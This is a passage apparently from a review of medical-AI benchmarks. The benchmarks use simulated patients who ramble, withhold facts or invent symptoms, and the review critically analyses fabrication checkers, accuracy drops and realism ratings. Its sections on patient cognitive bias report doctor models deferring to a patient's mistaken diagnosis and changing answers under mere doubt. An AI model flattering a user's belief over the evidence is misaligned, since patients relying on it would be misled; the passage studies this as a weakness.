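| Emotional state | Slightly worried | Expects the worst and exaggerates every symptom |
| Communication style | Tells stories but returns to the point | Keeps changing the subject |
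| Social and cultural reticence | Hesitates over very sensitive topics | Denies drinking or drug use until the doctor asks with empathy |
| Reasoning | Mentions having looked things up online | Insists on a self-diagnosis and dismisses other evidence |

In the main experiments, each noisy patient has two kinds of noise, at levels from 1 to 3. The researchers can also change one kind while keeping the others constant, which MAQuE's fixed sequence of controls didn't allow.

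### Checking a reply claim by claim

Llama 3.1 70B plays the patient. It receives the conversation so far, the noise instructions and the patient's record without the diagnosis, then drafts a reply of at most 50 words. In the paper's example, the patient has chest pain and takes metoprolol, a heart and blood pressure drug. The draft is, "My chest feels heavy, and I take my blood pressure pill."

A separate call to the model breaks the draft into medical claims, such as that the patient's chest feels heavy and that the patient takes a blood pressure medicine. It leaves out hesitation and expressions of feeling, since those can't contradict the record.

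A search step then looks up each claim in a database of about 80,000 medical phrases. The phrases come from the Unified Medical Language System, in which the US National Library of Medicine combines more than 200 medical vocabularies. The search compares meanings rather than spellings, so it can connect an everyday phrase with a drug name. It returns the five closest entries, each marked to show whether it is in this patient's record. Entries also include clinical details, such as the class of a drug, the conditions it treats or the part of the body where a symptom occurs.

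The last call checks each claim against those entries and the full record. The claim about a heavy chest passes because it matches "tightness in chest", which the database links to the patient's recorded chest pain. The closest entry for the pill is a general one for blood pressure treatment, which isn't in the record. But the results also include metoprolol, which is in the record and is listed in the database as a treatment for high blood pressure, so that claim passes too.

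If the patient says, "I also take my diabetes pill every morning," the search finds metformin (a diabetes drug) and a general entry for diabetes medicines. Neither is in the record or shares a class with the patient's own medicines, and the patient doesn't have diabetes, so the checker labels the claim a fabrication. The patient model must then rewrite the reply, and it is given a note listing the medicines the patient really takes. If two rewrites fail, the patient gives a stock answer, such as asking the doctor to try a different question.

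VeriSim makes two exceptions to keep the patient from becoming too precise. Claims too vague to check, such as "I feel weird", pass automatically. The patient may also deny a recorded fact if the noise explains the denial, so a reticent drinker can say that he doesn't drink. VeriSim therefore counts invented facts as fabrications, but not these planned denials.

Bonzi, Bourgeade and colleagues (2026), in *A French OSCE Dialogue Dataset and Controllable Virtual Patient System*, use a simpler loop for a French virtual patient built for exam practice. A language model scores each reply from 0 to 10 for agreement with the patient's sheet, and replies scoring 8 or lower go back for correction up to three times. Only 3.6% of replies needed correction, perhaps because this patient wasn't instructed to be confused. Correction raised the score in 79.5% of those cases, but the same model gave the scores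 and found the errors, so this is weak evidence that the replies became more accurate.

### How many inventions got through

Mansouri's team compared the full check with no check and with a language model that checked the patient model's replies without the medical database.

| Version | Fabrication rate | Realism (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| No checker | 24.2% | 4.18 |
| Checker without the database | 17.8% | 4.11 |
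| Full check | 6.7% | 4.05 |

The full check removed almost three quarters of the fabrications and lowered realism by 0.13 points. An earlier version of VeriSim had a fabrication rate of 9.3%. It judged each reply as a whole against lists of related terms, so it would accept an invented "I'm sweating a lot" from a patient with chest pain because the two often occur together. Sweating is evidence of a heart attack, so the invented symptom could change the diagnosis.

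Mansouri and colleagues describe these rates as shares of the patient's responses, but their judges answered one questionnaire per conversation, so the rates are probably shares of conversations. If 6.7% of individual replies contained a fabrication, a patient who gave seven replies, as in the paper's sample dialogues, would have about a 38% chance of inventing something during the conversation.

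The team also tested the checker on its own, using 200 claims that a physician and a nurse had labelled. It caught 71 of the 79 fabrications and wrongly flagged 5 of the 121 true claims. The eight fabrications it missed shared a drug class or a body part with something in the record. These are the most likely to mislead because they seem to belong to the case. If the man with the ulcer falsely said he took aspirin every day, the checker might miss it because aspirin and ibuprofen are in the same class of painkillers. Taking both would also make a bleeding ulcer more likely.

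Mansouri's team considers this test consistent with the 6.7% rate, but that depends on how many fabrications each affected conversation contains. A checker that catches 90% of fabrications should reduce the 24.2% rate to about 2.4% if each affected conversation contains one, and to close to 6.7% if each contains about three. If each contains fewer than three, the checker must miss more in live conversation than it did in the test.

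No claim that the checker flagged reached the doctor model, because VeriSim is designed to replace any reply that keeps failing the check with a stock answer. The remaining risk comes from claims the checker doesn't flag.

More noise also produced more fabrication, even with the checker running. Mansouri's team raised a patient's two kinds of noise together from level 0 to level 3 and measured how far the wording moved from the clean version, on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance rose from 0.12 to 0.63, while the share of replies faithful to the record fell from 99.6% to 93.3%. The team calls this fall essentially flat, although it means that errors rose from 0.4% to 6.7%. Most of that increase had already appeared at level 1.

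VeriSim also tested its method on a subset of cases with Qwen 2.5 72B replacing Llama as both patient and checker. The fabrication rate was 7.1% with Qwen and 6.7% with Llama, and realism was 4.08 and 4.05. This is good evidence that the loop works with more than one large open model. The test measured only the quality of the patients, so it doesn't show whether the doctor models would lose as much accuracy with a Qwen patient.

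### True to the record or believable

Whether 6.7% is a low rate depends on whether fabrication includes adding to a patient's record or only contradicting it. PatientSim has no checker and lets its patients add to their records. When Llama 3.1 70B, the model VeriSim uses, played those patients, Kyung and colleagues found that 41% of informative sentences added to the record, but only 3.2% of the sentences about recorded items contradicted it.

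Other checks usually count only contradictions, or let the rater decide what counts as an error. In *Think Like a Doctor* (2026), the simulated patient says it doesn't know when its profile has no answer, and three annotators found contradictions in two of 265 replies (0.75%). The physicians who audited *GPAgentBench-2K* judged 96.9% of replies consistent with the record, but they were instructed to count greetings and small talk as consistent. In *Artificial intelligence in perioperative medicine education*, four investigators put 547 questions to a language model about five scripted cases. They found no inappropriate fabrications, although 14.4% of the answers contained material that wasn't in the script. All three systems had low rates of contradiction without VeriSim's loop, but their figures aren't directly comparable with 6.7%.

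A realism score is unlikely to reveal an invented symptom, because a believable invention still seems realistic. This may be why VeriSim's realism score was highest without a checker. Checking can make a patient sound stiffer, and removing a false but convincing detail does not raise the score.

How much invented details matter depends on the purpose. A student practising an interview loses nothing if the man with the ulcer invents a job or a brother with asthma. When a doctor model is being scored, the harmful details are those that make the correct diagnosis less likely. One could test for this harm directly by deleting the invented sentence from a saved conversation, having the doctor model diagnose again, and counting how often the answer changes. This would measure how many diagnoses are lost to invented details, which a count of the inventions can't do.

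### Seven doctor models

VeriSim's 300 cases come from DDXPlus, a collection of synthetic patients, and from MIMIC-IV-ED, the emergency-department records that PatientSim also uses. Each doctor model interviewed clean and noisy versions of the patients, asking one question at a time and finishing with a diagnosis in its own words.

| Doctor model | Accuracy, clean patients | Accuracy, noisy patients | Drop in points | Increase in conversation length |
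|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 84.5% | 69.2% | 15.3 | 34.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82.1% | 65.5% | 16.6 | 35.3% |
| OpenBioLLM 70B (medical) | 79.2% | 63.1% | 16.1 | 36.0% |
| Meditron 70B (medical) | 78.4% | 62.8% | 15.6 | 35.2% |
| BioMistral 7B (medical) | 64.2% | 41.8% | 22.4 | 50.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.8% | 40.2% | 21.6 | 48.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 58.0% | 33.5% | 24.5 | 55.1% |

With 300 cases, even the smallest drop is more than four times its standard error, so chance can't explain it. The small models lost about 23 points on average and the large ones about 16. Relative to their accuracy with clean patients, the small models lost nearly twice as much as the large ones. Medical training didn't clearly reduce the loss at either size.

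To judge whether a free-text diagnosis matches the correct one, VeriSim first compares standard disease codes, then looks for synonyms in the medical database, and passes any unresolved pairs to a language model. This procedure agreed with human judgements on 96 of 100 sampled pairs. VeriSim also tried a strict comparison of the words and a lenient one by a language model alone. Qwen's drop stayed between 14.9 and 15.3 points and Mistral's between 24.2 and 24.6, so the choice of marking rule made little difference.

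In an appendix, VeriSim tests Qwen 2.5 72B with one, two and three kinds of noise. The model lost 9.7 points with one kind, 15.3 with two and 18.0 with three, so each added kind did less harm than the one before. Conversations grew 19% longer with one kind and 52% longer with three. The realism score fell to 3.71 with three kinds, because several problems in one short reply began to sound unnatural. Partly for that reason, VeriSim uses two kinds in its main experiments.

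Communication style and health literacy did the most harm, and emotion did the least. That fits MAQuE's results, where an anxious, uncertain patient barely changed accuracy.

Mansouri's team sorted the diagnostic failures into three causes:

- **Misdirection (43.6%).** The patient's digressions led the doctor model down the wrong path. A patient with pneumonia who rambles about a family trip, for example, may lead it to consider infections caught while travelling.
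- **Ambiguity (38.2%).** The doctor model didn't ask what an everyday phrase such as "sugar problems" meant.
- **Early commitment (18.2%).** The doctor model settled on a diagnosis before it had enough information, often because the patient was holding something back.

These percentages are exactly what 24, 21 and 10 failures out of 55 would give, so the analysis may cover only a small sample of the roughly 970 wrong diagnoses the seven models made with noisy patients. The models were also wrong in 27% of clean cases, against 46% of noisy ones, so more than half of the noisy failures might have happened without the noise. Sorting the failures by cause can't show which ones. Comparing the clean and noisy versions of each case would show which diagnoses changed from right to wrong.

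### How much of the drop comes from confusion

If 6.7% of conversations still contain a fabrication, fabrications can explain only part of the loss. Even if the doctor model would have got the diagnosis right in all of those conversations without them, they would account for only 6.7 points, and at least eight points of Qwen's drop would remain. If the rate instead describes single replies, fabrications could affect a much larger share of interviews and explain more of the drop.

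Withheld facts are probably a larger factor. A patient who hides his drinking or buries a symptom in a story gives the doctor model less information, so part of VeriSim's noise is a form of disclosure control. In one printed conversation, a 21-year-old man with a new HIV infection has sores in his mouth and on his genitals. He describes the mouth sores, hints at something embarrassing and asks to talk about something else. The doctor model drops the subject and diagnoses infectious mononucleosis (glandular fever). The test is fair because he made it clear that he was holding something back, and a good doctor would have returned to it. But the model's mistake was failing to draw him out, as there was no confused wording to misunderstand.

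In the same conversation, the man's first complaint is a terrible headache, and the doctor model asks about it next, but the headache isn't on the printed list of his symptoms. Either the list is shortened or the checker missed an invented symptom.

Noise can also change the facts that VeriSim is supposed to protect. In the paper's side-by-side example, the clean patient has had sharp, stabbing chest pain for three days. The noisy patient describes a heavy feeling and thinks it began last week or the week before. Doctors regard heaviness as more typical of a heart attack than stabbing, so the confused version gives different evidence and may even make the right diagnosis easier. The checker accepts it because the instructions allow vague timing and loose descriptions. In another conversation, a woman with chronic sinusitis can't remember whether her symptoms have lasted weeks or months. Duration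 separates the chronic form from the acute one, and the doctor model diagnoses the acute form. It might have done better by asking whether she already had symptoms at the time of some event she could date.

Some of the failures are also debatable. A 54-year-old woman having a panic attack reports sudden chest pain, a racing heart and breathlessness, and insists that she is having a heart attack. The doctor model orders heart tests but notes that severe anxiety can cause the same symptoms. VeriSim counts this as a misdiagnosis, although many doctors would also rule out a heart attack first. A frightened patient makes such caution more likely, so some of the drop in accuracy under emotional noise may reflect sensible behaviour that VeriSim scores as an error.

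The size of the drop may not apply to current systems. All seven doctor models are open-weight and date from 2023 or 2024, and the 70B models were compressed to save memory. The drop was larger for the small models than for the large ones, so it might be smaller still for stronger models, but two sizes of old model are a poor basis for predicting how much smaller.

The evidence for realism comes from the same physician and nurse, who rated 300 conversations. Their realism scores correlated at 0.84, and a language model's scores were close enough to theirs that it was used to rate the rest. Mansouri and colleagues acknowledge that more raters would strengthen the result and cite the cost of clinical experts. More raters would make the average steadier, but they would still mainly be judging whether each patient sounds natural and shows the noise assigned to it. Every noisy patient in the main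 experiments has two communication problems by design, and people who judge one conversation at a time can't tell whether a typical patient has two, one or none.

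## MedDialBench: which patient behaviours cause wrong diagnoses

*MedDialBench* deliberately makes the simulated patient invent symptoms, which VeriSim tries to keep from reaching the doctor model. Luo, Jiang and Wu, of Shanda Group, built MedDialBench to find out which difficult behaviours lead to wrong diagnoses, how much their severity matters, and whether two behaviours together do more harm than each would separately. MAQuE couldn't test the last of these because it added its controls in one fixed order.

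### A script for every case

MedDialBench builds on 107 cases that Schmidgall and colleagues compiled. GPT-5.2 turned each case into 8 to 16 facts that a patient could plausibly report, leaving out examination and laboratory findings. The simulated patient varies along five dimensions: logic, health beliefs, expression, disclosure and attitude. Each dimension has a cooperative baseline, a moderate level and an extreme level.

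A language model wrote a separate script for each case and behaviour, and the researchers reviewed the scripts by hand. One case is a 59-year-old man with benign paroxysmal positional vertigo, a harmless inner-ear condition that causes brief spinning when the head moves. In the withholding script, he hides 9 of his 15 facts. He plays down his vomiting because it embarrasses him. He doesn't mention that the spinning lasted three minutes or that a change of position set it off, because he thinks neither matters. He reveals a hidden fact only after the doctor model asks about it directly, explains why it matters and reassures him.

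Luo's team tested 17 versions of each patient: one cooperative, ten with one behaviour at one of its two levels, and six with a pair of extreme behaviours. Five doctor models from early 2026 each interviewed all 17 versions of 85 patients, for 7,225 conversations in total. Each interview lasted up to 20 turns, and the doctor model then gave a diagnosis in response to a separate prompt. Qwen3-Max judged whether the diagnosis was right, and it agreed closely with a second judge model (κ of 0.88 on 220 conversations).

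### Finding a model that could act the part

The team first compared four models in the role of the patient. Each model played two pilot cases with every behaviour at its extreme, and was scored on whether it carried out nine scripted actions, such as hiding night sweats at first or contradicting itself about dates. Claude Opus 4.5 carried out all nine, Qwen3-Max six, Gemini 3 Pro five and GPT-5.1 two. GPT-5.1 withheld some facts but otherwise behaved like a cooperative, slightly reserved patient.

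Smaller models followed the script less closely, even with one behaviour at a time. The best two scored 0.56 to 0.59 out of 1, against 0.93 for Claude Opus 4.5, and were especially poor at acting out incoherence and invention.

In any benchmark, if the patient model ignores its instructions to be difficult, the doctor model will look robust without having been tested. MAQuE's noise injection barely changed accuracy. The doctor model may have coped with the noise, or the patient model, GPT-4o-Mini, a small model from 2024, may have produced little of it. Two pilot cases are too few to rank patient models reliably, but they show that a benchmark should measure whether its patients follow their scripts. A judge model later checked 100 MedDialBench conversations and found that the patient had shown every required behaviour in 94% of the non-cooperative ones.

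### Inventing symptoms did the most harm

With a cooperative patient, the doctor models averaged 78.8% accuracy, ranging from 69.4% for Qwen 3.5 Plus to 90.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table shows how the average changed, in percentage points, when one behaviour was switched on.

| Dimension | Moderate level | Change | Extreme level | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Contradicts himself occasionally | −3.1 | Invents symptoms | −22.4 |
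| Health beliefs | Partly misunderstands his illness | −5.9 | Complete denial | −10.3 |
| Disclosure | Reluctant | −2.8 | Withholds facts | −9.9 |
| Attitude | Impatient | −6.6 | Dominant | −8.2 |
| Expression | Vague | +0.7 | Incoherent | +2.4 |

When patients invented symptoms, each model's accuracy fell by between 18.8 and 30.6 points. No other single behaviour had a statistically significant effect on all five models. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost the most and fell from first place to second, behind GPT-5.4. Accuracy with honest patients is therefore a poor guide to which model will be most accurate when patients invent symptoms, although the two models finished only three cases apart.

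Withholding had a statistically significant effect on only two models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With 85 cases, an effect of five or six points is a difference of about five patients. Luo's team ran each conversation once and made 80 comparisons with the baseline without mentioning a correction for the number of tests. At the usual threshold, about four would be significant by chance alone. The effect of invention is far too large and consistent to be due to chance, but the smaller effects, and the order of the middle rows in the table, are uncertain.

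The choice of cases also raises the baseline. The team kept only the 85 cases that at least one of the five models had diagnosed correctly with a cooperative patient. It considered the other 22 impossible to diagnose without a physical examination or imaging, but no doctor tried them, so some may have needed only better questions. Counting those 22 as failures would lower the average baseline from 78.8% to 62.6%. Some of the 85 may also have been included because of one lucky answer, which would make accuracy in the other conditions look slightly worse by comparison. That bias is probably small, because accuracy with vague and incoherent patients was no lower than the baseline.

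### Why incoherent speech was harmless here

The result for expression conflicts with those of other tests. In VeriSim, rambling and low health literacy did the most harm. In MedRoundsQA, Mohamed and colleagues found a gap of 7 to 8 points between the least and most educated patients.

Reply length is one likely reason for the difference. VeriSim limits its patients to 50 words, and MAQuE's linguistic variation limits them to one or two short sentences, so any digression takes space from a useful fact. MedDialBench's incoherent patients had no such limit and gave long replies. Coverage rose slightly for every doctor model, and the models needed fewer turns. The man with the bleeding ulcer, for example, could talk about his dog and his knee for a paragraph and still mention his black stools. Luo's team acknowledges that the result might change if the patient were both unclear and brief. The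 newer doctor models could also explain the difference. Running the incoherent patients again with a 50-word limit would show which explanation is right.

### False information and missing information

To explain the results, Luo's team groups the behaviours by their effect on the evidence. Patients who invent things give the doctor model false information, which the team calls "information pollution", while those who withhold things leave it with missing information, or an "information deficit".

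The main evidence for the distinction comes from comparing accuracy with coverage. Withholding and dominance lowered coverage by about 0.08 and accuracy by 8 to 10 points. Inventing lowered coverage by only 0.06 but accuracy by 22 points. The doctor models got nearly as many true facts from inventing patients as from cooperative ones, so the false facts must have caused most of the loss. In one withholding case, a patient with haemophilia hid his bruising, swollen joints and family history. The doctor models diagnosed bleeding after a tooth extraction, which was reasonable given the facts they had.

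MedDialBench concludes that better questioning can make up for missing information but not for false information. The first claim has some support. When patients were both withholding and dominant, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 lost less coverage than Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The first two models asked 17 or 18 questions per cooperative patient, while the other two asked about 10.

The second half of the conclusion is weaker. The two models that asked the most questions, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2, had the smallest and tied second-smallest losses when patients invented symptoms (18.8 and 20.0 points, against 22.4 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 30.6 for Gemini 3.1 Pro). Five models can't show that the extra questions caused this, but the conclusion predicts the opposite pattern. The conclusion also relies on a judge model's estimate of how often false statements caused a wrong diagnosis, which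 was 22% to 32% however many questions the doctor model asked. Two judge models agreed only moderately on that label (κ = 0.47).

In one MedDialBench example, a patient had neuroleptic malignant syndrome, a dangerous reaction to antipsychotic drugs that causes fever, rigid muscles and confusion. He invented a pounding headache and a sore neck, which together with his fever suggested meningitis, and four of the five models made that diagnosis. Claude Opus 4.6 got the diagnosis right after asking what medicines he took and learning that he was on the antipsychotic haloperidol. Asking about a different subject brought out a true fact that his false story couldn't explain, while more questions about the headache would only have produced more false detail.

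False information also varies more in its effect than the team's headline finding suggests. It includes denial and occasional contradiction, but denial lowered diagnostic accuracy about as much as withholding did, and occasional contradiction lowered it much less. The team notes that denial works more like a missing fact. The most damaging behaviour was specifically supplying positive evidence for a different disease.

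### When two behaviours combine

To test whether behaviours make each other worse, Luo's team compared the accuracy it observed with two behaviours against the accuracy it would expect if they acted independently:

O/E = (accuracy with both × baseline accuracy) / (accuracy with the first × accuracy with the second)

Average accuracy was 78.8% at baseline, 56.5% with inventing (72% of baseline) and 68.9% with withholding (87% of baseline). If the two acted independently, together they should leave about 63% of baseline accuracy, or 49.4%. The observed accuracy was 40.2%, which gives a ratio of observed to expected accuracy of 0.81. A ratio below 1 means that the pair did more harm than expected.

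| Pair | Observed accuracy | O/E |
|---|---|---|
| Inventing + withholding | 40.2% | 0.81 |
| Inventing + incoherent | 40.9% | 0.70 |
| Inventing + denial | 37.4% | 0.78 |
| Withholding + dominant | 67.3% | 1.09 |
| Withholding + incoherent | 69.2% | 0.97 |
| Withholding + denial | 60.0% | 0.99 |

Only the pairs that include inventing symptoms fall clearly below 1. The most striking is the pair with incoherence, which did no harm alone but lowered accuracy by another 15.5 points when the patient also invented symptoms. Testing incoherence only on honest patients would not have revealed this effect.

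The ratios are approximate. Treating the 425 conversations in each condition as independent gives a 95% range of roughly 0.69 to 0.96 for inventing plus withholding. The average ratio for that pair also combines different results across models. The published accuracies give 0.61 for Claude Opus 4.6 but 1.04 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the combination did no extra harm to Gemini's accuracy.

The man with vertigo shows how the extra harm can arise. All five models diagnosed him correctly when he only invented details and when he only withheld information. When he did both, four wrongly diagnosed a transient ischaemic attack, a brief stroke-like episode. The script for inventing details has him say at first that the spinning lasted 10 to 15 minutes, then admit under questioning that it was nearer three. With the withholding script added, he never corrected the false duration. Only Qwen 3.5 Plus asked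 whether the spinning had started when he changed position, for example by rolling over in bed, and he confirmed that it had.

Part of the effect may come from the patient model, Claude Opus 4.5. Luo's team attributes the wrong diagnosis partly to slurred speech and blurred vision, but neither is in the script it published for this man's invented symptoms. If the model added them itself, combining the two behaviours may have led it to invent more symptoms than it did with inventing alone, which would have given the doctor models stronger false evidence. Counting the invented symptoms in each conversation would show whether this happened.

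### What counts as correct when the patient misleads

MedDialBench marks a diagnosis as wrong if it doesn't match the patient's real disease, even when it fits what the patient said. In the case above, the patient reported fever, a severe headache and a stiff neck, and four of the models diagnosed meningitis. Someone with those symptoms should go to hospital with suspected meningitis, and ignoring them would be dangerous. It would have been better to suspect both meningitis and the real disease and test for them, but MedDialBench accepts only one diagnosis, gives no partial credit and provides no tests.

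How much a doctor should trust a reported symptom depends on how many patients invent it. Suppose the man with the bleeding ulcer says he gets chest pain when he climbs stairs. Assume that 60% of people with a heart condition and 6% of people with an ulcer have this pain, and that the two conditions were equally likely before he reported it. If every patient is truthful, the report raises the probability of a heart condition to 91%. If 5% of the people without the pain claim to have it, the probability is 85%. If half of them do, it is 60%.

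In ordinary care, the share of patients who exaggerate or invent symptoms is probably closer to 5% than to 50%. *MedDialBench* cites research that found exaggeration or invention in 15% to 50% of clinical assessments, depending on the context. *Detecting Malingered COVID‐19 Symptoms Using the Verifiability Approach* gives rates of faking or exaggerating for gain of about 5% in clinical samples and over 50% in forensic ones. The range of 17% to 67% in *Prevalence of symptom exaggeration among North American independent medical evaluation examinees* comes from people whose impairment an outside examiner was assessing, often with a benefit at stake. Such people have reason to exaggerate the condition they are claiming for, but little reason to imitate a second disease, as patients in the MedDialBench scripts often do.

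Patients withhold information much more often than they invent it. *Prevalence of and Factors Associated With Patient Nondisclosure of Medically Relevant Information* (Levy, Scherer and colleagues, 2018) surveyed 4,510 US adults online, and most said they had kept at least one kind of relevant information from a clinician, usually to avoid being judged or lectured. In MedDialBench, an inventing patient does about 2.3 times as much damage as a withholding one (22.4 points against 9.9), so withholding causes more wrong diagnoses overall if it is more than 2.3 times as common. It probably is, by a wide margin, although the surveys don't measure how often it happens in a single consultation. If so, a developer with limited time would gain more from teaching a model to draw out hidden facts than from teaching it to detect lies.

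The loss of accuracy also depends on how convincing the false evidence is. Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, showed models each case one observation at a time and planted evidence for a chosen wrong diagnosis in 318 cases. Strong false evidence lowered accuracy by up to 26.7 points more than weak false evidence of the same type. The 22-point loss in MedDialBench therefore applies to scripts that point towards a particular wrong disease, and a worried patient who exaggerates at random might lower accuracy less.

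Feng's team also offers a fairer way to score these cases. Three language models marked the earliest point in each case at which the evidence ruled out every alternative diagnosis. A doctor model that commits before that point has made an error, even if its diagnosis is right. For the patient with invented meningitis symptoms, such a rule could penalise a model that settled on meningitis without a test and credit one that kept both conditions open.

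### Checking the story against tests

Luo's team recommends checking what patients say against examinations, laboratory results or health records, but MedDialBench doesn't include any of these. For example, Qwen 3.5 Plus confirmed the diagnosis of the man with vertigo using a head-turning manoeuvre. The result of this physical test isn't among the facts that a MedDialBench patient receives, so the patient model presumably supplied it.

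Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *DynamicDx*, came closer to testing the remedy. They used 71 neurological cases, each with video of the real patient and a fixed chart of test results. In one experiment they reversed a share of the patient's answers and left the test results unchanged. With 80% of the answers reversed, accuracy fell for all five models, including by 18.3 points for Gemma-4-31B and 14.1 for MiniMax-M3. GPT-5.6-luna ordered 13.2 tests per patient instead of 8.5, but did not find a larger share of the decisive results.

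True test results can't correct a false history if that history leads the model to order the wrong tests. One patient had a tremor from an inherited nerve disease. When seven of his 18 answers were reversed, the model still placed 14 orders, but it replaced the nerve tests that would have pointed to the cause with stroke imaging. The experiment is harsher than real life because the models couldn't ask follow-up questions about the reversed answers, but milder because random reversals don't add up to a coherent false story.

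### Patients with a wrong diagnosis in mind

If the facts of a case stay the same and only the patient's opinion changes, the correct answer stays the same too. Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026) tried to do this with 1,273 licensing-exam cases in *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*. GPT-4o-Mini plays a patient who believes one of the wrong answer options. The patient gives the facts of the case but stresses those that fit this belief and plays down the others. After three rounds, the doctor model picks one of the four options.

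Accuracy fell by 7 to 39 points compared with an unbiased patient. GPT-3.5 fell from 64% to 25%, which is what guessing would give, while GPT-4o fell from 82% to 74%. Between 47% and 81% of the errors matched the patient's belief, against the 33% Zuo and colleagues would expect if errors were spread evenly over the three wrong options. But they chose the most plausible wrong option as the patient's belief, and it would attract more than a third of the errors anyway. The high figures still show that models were deferring to the patient, but the lowest could be largely due to that option's plausibility.

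Their remedy was to have one model hold the conversation and a second, o1-mini, make the diagnosis from the transcript. Accuracy with biased patients rose by 10 to 39 points for five of the six models. Part of that gain came from o1-mini being better at diagnosis, since accuracy with unbiased patients also rose. The gap in accuracy between biased and unbiased patients is therefore a better measure of resistance to bias. Using a separate diagnostician narrowed this gap most for GPT-3.5, the weakest model, from 39 points to 15, but widened it for GPT-4o, the strongest, from 8.5 to 12.4.

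All of these doctor models date from 2024 or earlier. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones with a stricter design. The doctor model reads the whole case and lists its likely diagnoses, and then the patient insists on a different one for three turns without adding any medical facts, so any move towards the patient's belief is an error. On average, the nine models adopted the belief as their leading diagnosis in 23.2% of conversations. When the belief was a close alternative to the right answer, Claude Sonnet 5 adopted it in 10.7% of conversations and GPT-5.6 Luna in 15.7%. Both models lost about 12 points of accuracy on the exam cases, so recent models still have this weakness.

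The models changed their leading diagnosis in 65% of conversations with a control patient who had no belief and only expressed mild doubt. This makes MedDialBench's results for denial and dominance harder to interpret, because a patient's objection alone may shift the diagnosis, even if no fact is false or missing.

### Difficult behaviour in existing dialogues

Each of these patients follows instructions that researchers wrote. In *Beyond Idealized Patients*, Li, Jie and colleagues (2026) instead looked for difficult behaviour in existing medical dialogues, some from real consultations and some role-played. Their benchmark, CPB-Bench, has 692 dialogues with at least one of four behaviours: contradicting oneself, stating something medically false, proposing a diagnosis or treatment, and resisting care. The four don't include inventing symptoms, which a transcript alone could rarely reveal.

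Each dialogue stops just after the difficult statement, and the doctor model writes the next reply. The benchmark doesn't need a correct diagnosis because it scores how the model handles the statement. When a parent says she has given her baby a little millet porridge and then says she has given no new foods, a reply fails if it relies on either statement without resolving the contradiction.

Failures were rare. Llama 3.1 8B failed 68 times, GPT-4 22 times, Claude Sonnet 4.5 ten times and GPT-5 twice. Contradictions occur in only 13% of the dialogues but account for 100 of the 189 failures across 11 models. In MedDialBench, occasional contradiction lowered scores by only three points. The two results are compatible because a doctor model can overlook a contradiction about a minor fact and still reach the right diagnosis. The failure counts are also low partly because 595 of the 692 dialogues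 are Chinese, and because GPT-4o did the first screening for failures, so people never saw most of the ones it missed.

When the team continued the 189 failed conversations with a simulated patient, the doctor models corrected themselves in only four.

Harder versions of the same behaviours produced far more failures. The team edited 50 dialogues so that the patient reported a dangerous or impossible measurement as if it were normal, after finding a real patient who called a blood sugar of 800 "under control". GPT-4 failed to question 31 of the 50 values, Claude Sonnet 4.5 nine, and Gemini 2.5 Flash two.

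Telling a model to be more suspicious can reduce its failures but also make it correct patients unnecessarily. Li and colleagues added an instruction that described the four kinds of failure and told the model to avoid them. GPT-4's failures fell from 30 to 1 by the automatic judge's count, but its unnecessary corrections on 352 ordinary statements rose from 3 to 45. Claude Sonnet 4.5's failures fell from 14 to 5, and its unnecessary corrections rose from 0 to 23. Most patients are honest most of the time, so a test that contains only misleading patients would reward a doctor model for doubting everyone.

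One way to score suspicion properly is to record when the patient is being honest. In *Honesty-Aware Multi-Agent Framework for High-Fidelity Synthetic Data Generation*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give each simulated psychiatric patient an honesty setting for each topic, and the interviewing model records its suspicions during the interview. Comparing the settings with the suspicions would show whether the interviewer doubted the right statements. The signs that clinical psychologists use to detect faking could serve as a guide. *The Average Patient* (2026) lists these as rare symptoms, improbable combinations and implausible severity. They would be less useful against MedDialBench's patients, whose invented symptoms are meant to be medically plausible.

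## Comparing simulated patients with records of real ones

Most of the difficult patients in these tests follow scripts that researchers wrote, so the results depend on how well the researchers guessed what real patients do. Researchers usually check the scripts by asking a few clinicians whether the simulated patients seem realistic. Fewer teams have compared simulated patients with records of real people, and in those comparisons the simulations look less realistic.

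### What clinicians' ratings can show

The audit of *GPAgentBench-2K* is typical. Two physicians judged whether each patient reply was plausible in two conversations from each of 16 doctor models, one with an ordinary patient and one with a forgetful or disoriented patient. This test is easy to pass, since "I'm not sure" would nearly always be plausible.

For *DischargeBench*, two emergency physicians talked to 48 simulated patients and rated their personality, education, health literacy, recall and medical coherence. At least 91% of the ratings on each criterion were favourable. But four of the five criteria compare the patient with its assigned role. If the role of an anxious patient is a caricature, a model that plays it faithfully still gets top ratings on those four. *DischargeBench* notes that the benchmark hasn't yet been validated against real conversations.

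Realism ratings also depend on which transcripts are rated. Clinical psychologists rated 46 conversations from *DIPSY* for realism on a scale of 1 to 5. The researchers left out conversations with two doctor models that tended to repeat questions, because the simulated patients kept repeating their denials and might have received lower ratings for it. A real patient would probably get annoyed or ask why the doctor keeps bringing it up, so those conversations would have been a good test of realism.

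Clinicians who compare two simulators directly may disagree. *Think Like a Doctor* changed PatientSim so that patients describe their current symptoms less precisely, for example without saying when a pain started or what makes it worse. Three physicians read 41 dialogues in which only the patient's last reply differed between the simulators, without knowing which simulator had written it. They preferred the vaguer patient in 19 dialogues (46.3%) and the original in 10 (24.4%), and rated the two comparable in the other 12. If the physicians had no preference, a split at least as uneven as 19 to 10 would occur about one time in seven.

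The physicians' agreement was close to zero, at 0.06 on Gwet's AC1, a relative of Cohen's kappa that is more reliable when most answers fall into one category. Two of the three physicians agreed in 70% of the dialogues, but if three people chose at random among three answers, at least two would match 78% of the time. AC1 rose to 0.48 on the cases where the physicians felt confident, and the team attributes the low overall figure to cases outside the physicians' specialties. The physicians' comments do support vagueness as a sign of authenticity. In a separate review of ten complete dialogues, two physicians also noticed flaws that a single reply would rarely reveal, such as patients who abruptly mentioned a symptom late in the conversation.

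*Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review* describes how the health company Verily tested its symptom-guidance tool on simulated patients. Support for the simulator came from earlier work, in which clinicians reviewed simulated conversations and found them highly consistent with the written cases. That review checked the simulator's accuracy but not whether real users would write the way it does.

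### Language models as judges of realism

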